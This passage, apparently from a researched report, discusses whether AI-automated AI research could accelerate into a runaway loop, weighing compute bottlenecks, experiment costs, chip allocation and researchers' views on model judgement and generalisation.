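The column for an elasticity of 0.5 uses the same bottleneck formula, with f equal to one third. All three assumptions give fairly similar results for today's productivity gains. At a thousandfold gain, research has almost stopped speeding up under one assumption, while another allows an enormous acceleration. Forecasts of a runaway loop depend most on which assumption is right, and this is hard to tell from recent data.

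In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of staff and computation. They and Cunningham now describe the results as inconclusive. One difficulty is that researchers may need larger experiments as the final models grow.

Companies use a lot of computation for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly feed into a released model. This suggests that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't rule out that researchers could find a substitute if they had to.

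After security problems in August, OpenAI placed new restrictions on its Astra model, which cut the number of chips in use for RL on models of that class by 59% within a week. Researchers moved chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarce. However, the figures do not show how useful those experiments were, and a company will usually find some use for chips it has already paid for.

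AI can also reduce the computation that experiments need. Anthropic's optimisation task is an extreme example, since a program that runs 52 times as fast lets a researcher run 52 experiments with the computation one used to need. Agents can also find bugs before a run starts. These savings are limited once the code is already efficient, but choosing experiments better might continue to save computation.

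It is harder to tell whether small experiments can replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that many algorithmic improvements help more at large scale than at small scale. If so, an agent that tests on small models will miss some of the best ideas, and a company will need more training computation to get their full benefit. Similarly, the supervision method that Claude's agents found worked on small models but did not transfer cleanly to large ones.

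As an inexpensive way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of each would give better evidence, but few companies would want to pay for it.

Money can ease the limit, because better models earn revenue that pays for more chips. Global computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This is also a feedback loop, but a slower one, because it depends on chip factories and power stations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that, in its mathematical model, growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle takes shrinks quickly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took three months, for example, there could be no more than four cycles a year, however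 capable the agents were.

### Whether judgement would still hold research back

Research could stall at whatever the models do worst, even with plenty of chips. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, answered that work gets held up wherever a model has poor judgement or cannot check itself. Each new model removes some of these weaknesses, he said, and people then discover others. He thinks this cycle explains why writing far more code doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

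Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, raised the possibility that models will excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalise well enough to the real world. He considers this unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said the outcome depends on how far the current method, training transformers (the standard network design) with RL, falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip. Many people expect that once an agent is even slightly better than every human researcher, running a million copies would overcome any other bottleneck. If the current method has a low performance limit, the copies would have to discover a different one.

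Schulman's account fits the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents could build anything they chose to but picked poor experiments and kept going. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquired good judgement, people could spend their time choosing directions and leave the rest to it. If choosing directions took 5% of the work, staff could become up to 20 times as productive under the bottleneck formula. That limit accounts only for people's time, and the experiments would still need chips.

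Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. This could happen even if the feedback is too weak today, because agents that needed no supervision would remove the human part of the bottleneck. METR similarly says, in its review of Anthropic's February report, that the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

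An acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. In another version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, many of which a program can check. AI could then improve much faster at mathematics, software and making AI efficient than at work where good data is scarce and people have to judge the results.
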